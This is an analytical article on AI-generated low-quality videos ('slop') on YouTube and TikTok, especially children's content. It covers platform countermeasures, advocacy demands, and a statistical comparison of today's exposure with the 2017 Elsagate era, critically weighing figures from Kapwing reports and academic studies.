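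A survey score is another proxy for a video's value, though probably a closer one than watch time, because a viewer can watch to the end and still regret it. But the survey measures how a video feels, not whether it was accurate or useful. The easiest way to raise the score is to remove the visible signs of AI, so a polished explainer with false claims might do well. Viewers who dislike all AI might also mark down a good video, and makers could ask friends to rate their work highly.

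Surveys also produce much less data than clicks. If, for illustration, one view in a thousand led to an answer, a typical JoJoFunland video with 400 views would usually get none. The channel's 7,770 videos would together get about 3,100 answers, enough to judge the channel but too late to screen its first uploads. YouTube has long trained software to predict how viewers would answer other satisfaction surveys, and it could use the answers about slop the same way.

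A two-year-old can't answer the question, and a parent taking the phone back might answer it without having seen the video. Software trained on adults' answers would predict what an adult would think of a toddler's video. That might still be useful, since most adults would recognise a garbled alphabet as slop. They would be less likely to object to a pleasant cartoon of a baby eating honey, unless they knew that honey can cause infant botulism.

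### Recommending AI content less often

Flynn reported that YouTube says it has reduced recommendations of low-quality AI music, but the company hasn't published figures showing the effect. Viewers can't simply switch AI content off, but Oisin (2026), in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, suggested watching fewer Shorts to limit it.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence, from a live experiment on a social media platform. The platform ran an AI detector on every post with more than 500 views, or millions of posts a day. It identified creators who posted excessive amounts of AI content, exempted those with high engagement, and showed the others' posts less often to new and occasional users. After six weeks, occasional users viewed 0.21% more posts than a comparison group.

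The platform therefore had a commercial reason to demote unpopular AI content. But the engineers exempted the creators whose posts did best on the proxy, then judged the result by views, another proxy. The experiment shows that a feed can, without losing views, remove AI content that bores people, but not whether a platform would demote AI videos that hold people's attention and are bad for them.

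Synthetic media accounted for 9.31% of the moderation decisions Instagram reported to an EU database between January 2025 and September 2026, according to an audit of labels. Instagram removed or demoted the content in almost all of those cases, but the database doesn't show how much AI content Instagram left alone.

### Human makers who lose out

Some people who run faceless channels say YouTube's measures against slop have hurt them even though they make everything themselves, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). The article reports that YouTube's recommendations now favour people who appear on camera. Fstoppers mentions voiceover explainers and ambient videos among the human-made work this would penalise.

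YouTube hasn't confirmed such a preference, and a channel can lose views for many other reasons, including competition from AI videos. But its payment rules make it easier for creators who appear on camera to prove their work is their own. A video that reuses other material can qualify for payment if the creator is visible in it. Otherwise, the creator has to explain what they added.

A human face is also a poor test of whether AI made a video. Some of the fake war news channels had AI presenters, and Virelox offered human presenters $26 a video to read scripts, so a channel could pass the test without improving the script. An honest animator who stays off camera for privacy would fail it.

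Google's researchers report that fewer than 1% of the groups their system closed were later restored. Fstoppers points out that even 1% would be about 500 groups, and that the figure counts only people who appealed and won, not those who gave up or lost a valid appeal. Those who win don't get back the views they missed while their channels were closed.

*YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) links to a case in which YouTube mistakenly stopped paying a person with the nerve disease ALS who speaks with an AI voice, then apologised and restored the payments. YouTube has not given an error rate or a timetable for appeals for the new music rule, according to GeekRadar.

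### The same companies supply the tools

Over a million channels used YouTube's AI tools in December 2025, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026), which summarises a BBC article. Google has since made its Omni Flash generator free in YouTube Shorts. Meta added Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, to its AI app in September 2025.

These companies can gain from offering AI tools even if they dislike slop. A generator keeps creators on the platform and gives the feed more videos to recommend, some of which will be popular. But if the free generator makes an upload cost almost nothing, the company has to refuse payment for nearly every popular slop video to remove the motive for posting slop.

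OpenAI also launched Sora as an app with its own feed in September 2025 but has since closed it. The closure removed little of the supply of AI video, since Sora's public feed accounted for less than 0.5% of the AI clips in Coignion and colleagues' estimate.

Google's AI Futures Fund also backs Animaj, an AI-powered children's entertainment studio, according to Gioino. Backing from a fund isn't the same as the "purchase" by YouTube that Franz referred to. The investment gives Google a stake in AI-made children's videos being acceptable, but backing a professional studio doesn't prove that Google wants mass-produced slop.

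### What Fairplay asked for

In Fairplay's open letter of April 2026, more than 200 organisations and experts asked YouTube to end that investment. They also asked YouTube to label all AI content, ban it from YouTube Kids, ban AI videos marked as made for children on the main site, and stop recommending AI content to anyone under 18. They asked for parents to have a switch for AI content that is off by default.

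YouTube told Gioino that it limits AI content on YouTube Kids, lets parents block channels, and requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. It was also developing labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date.

Fairplay's strongest argument is that YouTube's answer does little for toddlers who watch cartoons on the main site. Parents can't block thousands of channels one at a time, and the disclosure requirement applies only to realistic content, not animation. Turning AI-generated videos off by default would protect children whose parents never look at the settings, if YouTube could identify those videos.

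Fairplay's letter also cites $4.25 million in annual revenue for top AI slop channels aimed at children. That is almost exactly Kapwing's estimate for Bandar Apna Dost alone, and that estimate has the same problem as the other earnings estimates. The argument for protecting toddlers doesn't depend on the figure.

A complete ban would also exclude people like Engelbrecht who use AI and check every frame. On YouTube Kids, families would still have other videos, so the loss might be small. On the main site, the ban would be harder to enforce because it depends on the "made for kids" marker. Makers can already earn more by leaving the marker off, and a ban would give them another reason to do so. The limit on recommendations to under-18s would have a similar weakness, because a two-year-old watching on a parent's phone appears to be an adult user.

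## How today's exposure compares with 2017

Platforms are changing their rules on the assumption that feeds have got worse. To test this, researchers need the same measurements from before and after AI video became cheap to make, but they have taken only a few.

A fair comparison would cover four things in each period:

- **Share of uploads.** This is the fraction of new videos that are of the kind in question. It measures what makers produce, whether or not anyone watches.
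- **Share of what viewers are shown.** Feeds promote some uploads thousands of times as often as others, so this can differ enormously from the share of uploads.
- **How bad each exposure is.** A dull song about a bus and a cartoon of Peppa drinking bleach each count as one video, but they don't affect a child equally.
- **How closely engagement tracks quality.** This requires people to rate videos without seeing the view counts. It bears most directly on the gap between proxy and goal.

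### Nobody knows what share of uploads is AI-generated

YouTube and TikTok don't give researchers a representative sample of their videos, so most studies start from searches, recommendations or popular channels. In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) instead use the 11-character identifier that every YouTube video has. They search for random identifiers until they have found enough real videos to describe the whole site. They record views, length and language but not content, so their tools don't measure what share of videos is AI-generated.

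A YouTube video with 150 views has more views than about 68% of all videos on the site, and one with a few thousand is in the top 10%. Mintz and Bozzi found a median of 2,500 views for AI children's videos, which is low for a business but high for YouTube. It is high partly because they left out the least-watched videos.

Ye, Mehta and colleagues, in *Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok*, use random samples of TikTok videos from before and after AI video appeared, which is the right design, but their abstract gives no percentage. For text, Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of webpages in July 2026. Many of the sampled pages were older than ChatGPT, and a sample of all YouTube videos would have the same problem unless researchers separated new uploads from old ones.

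### One new account's Shorts

Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, is the source of the most quoted figure for what feeds show. The company opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts in the feed. It counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%) and 165 compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality "brainrot" videos (33%). The first 16 Shorts included neither.

Kapwing probably counted most or all of the 104 AI-generated videos among the 165 brainrot videos, though it doesn't say how many belonged to both groups. Its summary says that AI slop or brainrot may make up 21% to 33% of the feed, and it describes brainrot as "often generated with AI". If the groups had been separate, they would have totaled 269 videos, or 54% of the feed, and Kapwing could have reported that more striking figure. PPC Land's *One third of YouTube Shorts feed now consists of AI-generated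 slop* does treat the 104 as additional to the 165. At least 61 of the brainrot videos were not among the AI-generated ones.

The usual formula for the sampling error of a percentage gives

√(0.208 × 0.792 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. Doubling this gives a 95% range of about 17% to 24%.

That range is too narrow, because the formula assumes 500 independent draws from an unchanging feed, and feeds react to the person scrolling. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that TikTok changes how much personalised content an account gets based on the account's own signals. If YouTube does the same, someone who pauses on a strange video to decide whether it is AI may get more like it. If similar videos came in such long runs that the 500 were only as informative as 50 independent ones, the range would be about 10% to 32%.

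Even the wider range describes only one account. A new account in another country, or on another day, might have a very different feed, and a single account isn't enough to estimate that variation. By comparison, *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) analyses short videos from an experiment with 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok.

The labels are uncertain too. Kapwing describes the 104 videos as "AI-generated" in the results, but its stated aim was to count AI slop, and it later called the same videos "AI brainrot". It is unclear whether a good AI video would have counted. Kapwing also doesn't mention a second person checking the labels, and convincing AI videos may have been missed.

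The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* points out that Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes AI-powered video tools. Kapwing's *55 AI-Generated Video Statistics* tells readers who use AI video that they are "part of a mainstream shift". It isn't obvious which way this interest would bias the count. A high number makes AI video look normal but also bad, though a striking number brings publicity in either case.

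### TikTok and the leading channels

Kapwing ran a similar test on TikTok in May 2026. According to *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) in a new account's feed were AI slop. A heading on the same page gives the share as one in three, which doesn't match the count. Kapwing concluded that new TikTok users get about three times as much slop as new YouTube users.

The two tests aren't similar enough to support that comparison. They were seven months apart, and YouTube deleted some of the largest slop channels in between. The definition also changed. In the TikTok test, Kapwing counted any video with obvious AI visuals, along with low-quality compilations that had AI scripts and voices. The YouTube report doesn't mention such compilations. Each test again used only one account.

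Kapwing also checked 2,000 videos on TikTok's pages for popular children's tags and classed 57% as AI slop. The share ranged from about 10% for #babytok to 97% for #cartoonkids. It was under 2% in fitness, music and fashion. The 57% covers only videos that TikTok features on certain tag pages, although Kapwing describes it as the share of all TikTok videos aimed at children. A child who never opens those pages may see far more or far less AI slop.

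For its YouTube report, Kapwing also looked at the top 100 trending channels in every country. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025) reports that 278 of the 15,000 channels surveyed were AI slop channels, with 63 billion views in total. These channels had 221 million subscribers and made up 1.9% of the survey, but the share varied widely between countries. Kapwing found 20 in Pakistan's top 100 and nine in that of the United States.

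The 63 billion views show that AI slop can reach enormous audiences, but its share of viewing can't be calculated from them because Kapwing gives no total for the other 14,722 channels. The revenue estimate of $117 million a year is much weaker evidence, because it implies about $1.86 per thousand lifetime views, far above what Shorts usually earn. Kapwing's estimate for the deleted channels also implies a rate far above the usual one.

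### A simulated toddler in 2018

*Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) provides the best baseline for the Elsagate videos, from about a year after the scandal. The team started with about 12,000 videos. They found some by searching for phrases used on a Reddit forum about Elsagate, and others by searching for ordinary children's videos with phrases such as "learn colors for kids". The rest were random or popular videos. The team then followed YouTube's top ten recommendations from each video for up to three steps, which added about 845,000 more.

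Three people reviewed each video in a smaller set, and the final collection had 4,797 labelled videos. The reviewers called a video disturbing if it was aimed at children aged one to five but contained, for example, sexual hints, child abuse, frightening scenes or horror sound effects. Their agreement was only moderate.

Papadamou and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts videos into categories. It used titles, tags, thumbnails and statistics such as likes, but not the footage. It separated appropriate videos from inappropriate ones, which also included adult material not aimed at toddlers, with 84.3% accuracy. A program that called every video appropriate would have been right 72% of the time.

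The classifier flagged 1.05% of the 233,337 videos connected with the Elsagate searches and 0.45% of the 154,957 connected with the other children's searches.

To estimate a child's chance of reaching such a video, the team simulated a toddler who clicks at random. The program searched for a phrase, picked one of the top ten results, then picked a random recommendation, and continued for ten steps. It made 100 runs for each phrase. At least one flagged video appeared in 3.5% of runs that began with phrases from the Elsagate forum, after inappropriate words had been removed, and in 1.3% of runs that began with the other children's phrases.

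Those chances are probably much too low, because the classifier missed most of the disturbing videos. The team checked all 338 videos the classifier had flagged during the walks and found that 84.6%, or about 286, were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed as appropriate and found that 1.6% were disturbing. If that rate held for all the videos it passed, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing ones.

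Adding the two groups gives about 3,100 disturbing videos, or 1.8% of those the simulated toddler encountered. If they were spread evenly, about 16% of ten-video walks would include at least one. This estimate is very rough because the check found only about five disturbing videos, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 7% and a third. Some walks also started from Elsagate phrases that still contained inappropriate words, which few parents would type.

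The simulation clicked at random, which a real child doesn't do, and left out viewing history and the YouTube Kids app. The data also come from after YouTube's removals of late 2017, so the figure for 2017 was probably higher. Many disturbing videos survived those removals. By May 2019, those in the labelled set had been online for 942 days on average, and only about a fifth were no longer available. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) shows examples of disturbing children's videos still available in May 2022.

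The labelled set also gives a rough estimate of the share of uploads that were disturbing videos aimed at toddlers. Of the 966 videos in the set that came from a service supplying random YouTube identifiers, five (0.5%) were of this kind. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%, and the team didn't test whether the service's choices were random.

### Engagement and independent ratings

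Papadamou and colleagues also found that, among Elsagate-related videos, those they labelled suitable had substantially more views than those they labelled disturbing. That suggests the feed didn't generally favour the worst material, although YouTube may already have deleted the most popular disturbing videos. The disturbing videos had a higher proportion of likes, which the team took as a sign that someone had manipulated the likes.

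No similar comparison exists for AI-made children's videos, but two recent studies show how researchers could make one. In *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, Wei, Yang and Chen (2026) studied YouTube channels that star real children. They used AI models and rules to score each video from 0 to 1 for signs that the child was being exploited, such as exaggerated distress or scripted work, and checked a sample of the scores against human judgements. Across 4,208 videos, those with higher scores tended to get more views. The correlation was only 0.23, but after adjusting for each channel's popularity, a score of 1 was associated with 4.4 times as many views as a score of 0.

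*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), by contrast, found that potentially harmful videos featuring teenagers got fewer likes than harmless ones on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. Both results may be right, because people often watch things they wouldn't publicly like. Neither study measured how good a video was for its viewer, and Wei and colleagues excluded animation, so neither can substitute for the missing comparison.

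### The two periods side by side

A dash in the table marks a missing measurement.

| | Elsagate videos (data from about 2018) | AI videos (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uploads | About 0.5% disturbing and aimed at toddlers (5 of 966 videos) | — |
| Share of what viewers are shown | About 1.8% disturbing, in simulated walks from children's and Elsagate searches | 21% AI-generated in one new YouTube account's Shorts; 59% AI slop in one new TikTok account's feed |
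| How bad each exposure is | — | — |
| How closely engagement tracks quality | Among Elsagate-related videos, disturbing ones had fewer views but a higher proportion of likes | — |

The severity row is empty because nobody has rated videos from both periods on the same scale. Papadamou and colleagues put horror sound effects and child abuse under one label, and Kapwing didn't grade its videos at all.

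The 21% and 1.8% figures measure different things, so their ratio does not show that the problem is twelve times as large as it was. The 21% covers AI-generated videos, including gentle lullabies, while the 1.8% covers disturbing videos, including those made without AI, such as a skit in which a costumed Catwoman tries to poison Elsa.

A direct comparison would require applying the 2018 definition of disturbing videos to Kapwing's 104 AI videos. Two disturbing videos would have made up 0.4% of the feed, nine would have matched the 1.8% in the simulated walks, and thirty would have made up 6%. Kapwing didn't publish the information needed to count them. Even with a count, the audiences would differ, since Kapwing's account belonged to a general new user and the simulated toddler started from searches for cartoons.

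The format has also changed. YouTube had no Shorts in 2017, and children mostly moved from one longer video to another by clicking or through autoplay. Suppose a typical video lasted five minutes then and a typical Short lasts 20 seconds now (both lengths are invented). A child could watch 12 of the older videos in an hour and, if 1.8% were disturbing, would see a disturbing one about every five hours. An hour of Shorts would include 180 videos, about 37 of them AI-generated. The change therefore looks smaller when measured as a share of videos than as encounters per hour. But a viewer can swipe past a Short after two seconds, so each encounter may matter less.

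### Wider and milder, or much the same

This evidence may mean that exposure is now far wider but usually milder. Disturbing videos were a small percentage of the videos the simulated toddler encountered, even after correcting for those the classifier missed. About one in five Shorts shown to Kapwing's new account were AI-generated, although the account hadn't searched for anything. The New York Times session that followed a CoComelon video suggests that the share can be even higher in children's feeds.

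The most popular AI channels also seem much tamer than the worst of Elsagate. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel whose 140 videos have 2.02 billion views, or about 14 million each, mostly shows cute pets defeating wild animals. Another leading channel shows Jesus answering quiz questions to beat Satan and the Grinch. If a video like this does a twentieth as much harm per view as a disturbing one but gets twenty times as many views, the total harm is the same. But nobody has measured either number, and some viewers may enjoy the pet videos without being harmed.

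Alternatively, AI videos may have mostly replaced older mass-produced videos, with little change for the viewer. Before generative AI, feeds were already full of template cartoons, toy unboxings and versions of "Finger Family". Viewing time is limited, so every AI Short takes the place of some other video. If it replaces a cheaply made compilation or a nursery rhyme animated with stock models, the viewer has lost very little. At least 61 of the brainrot videos in Kapwing's feed weren't AI-generated, so low-quality video doesn't depend on AI.

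The best repeated measurement concerns misinformation for adults. For Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, professional fact-checkers rated random samples of posts on subjects of public interest, weighted by exposure so that widely seen posts were more likely to be selected. On TikTok, about 25% of posts were misleading in October 2025, up from about 20% in the previous round, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council. Of the misleading posts, 24% contained AI-generated content.

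Multiplying those figures suggests that about 6% of the TikTok posts were both misleading and AI-generated. About 20% of the remaining posts would have been misleading, much as in the previous round. This is consistent with AI adding to existing misinformation, but it isn't proof, because the first round didn't count AI content. AI posts may have replaced other misleading posts while misinformation grew for a different reason.

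For short videos, older data could help decide between the two readings. If Kapwing counted all its AI videos as brainrot, then 61 of the other 396 videos, or 15%, were also brainrot. An older feed should have been about 15% brainrot if AI videos were simply added to it, or about 33% if they replaced other brainrot.

*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* collected Shorts in April and May 2023, before cheap video generators arrived, and was able to download 931 of them. Several people could rate those videos alongside a new sample from similar profiles, without knowing which year each came from. With 931 videos, the basic sampling error is about three percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 33% should be easy to detect. The profiles were set up to study recommendations to children and teenagers, so they match Elsagate's audience better than a general new account would. If the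 raters also scored how frightening, misleading or useful each video was, they could fill in the missing row for how bad each exposure is. Comparing their scores with the view counts would show whether engagement has become a worse guide to quality since 2023.
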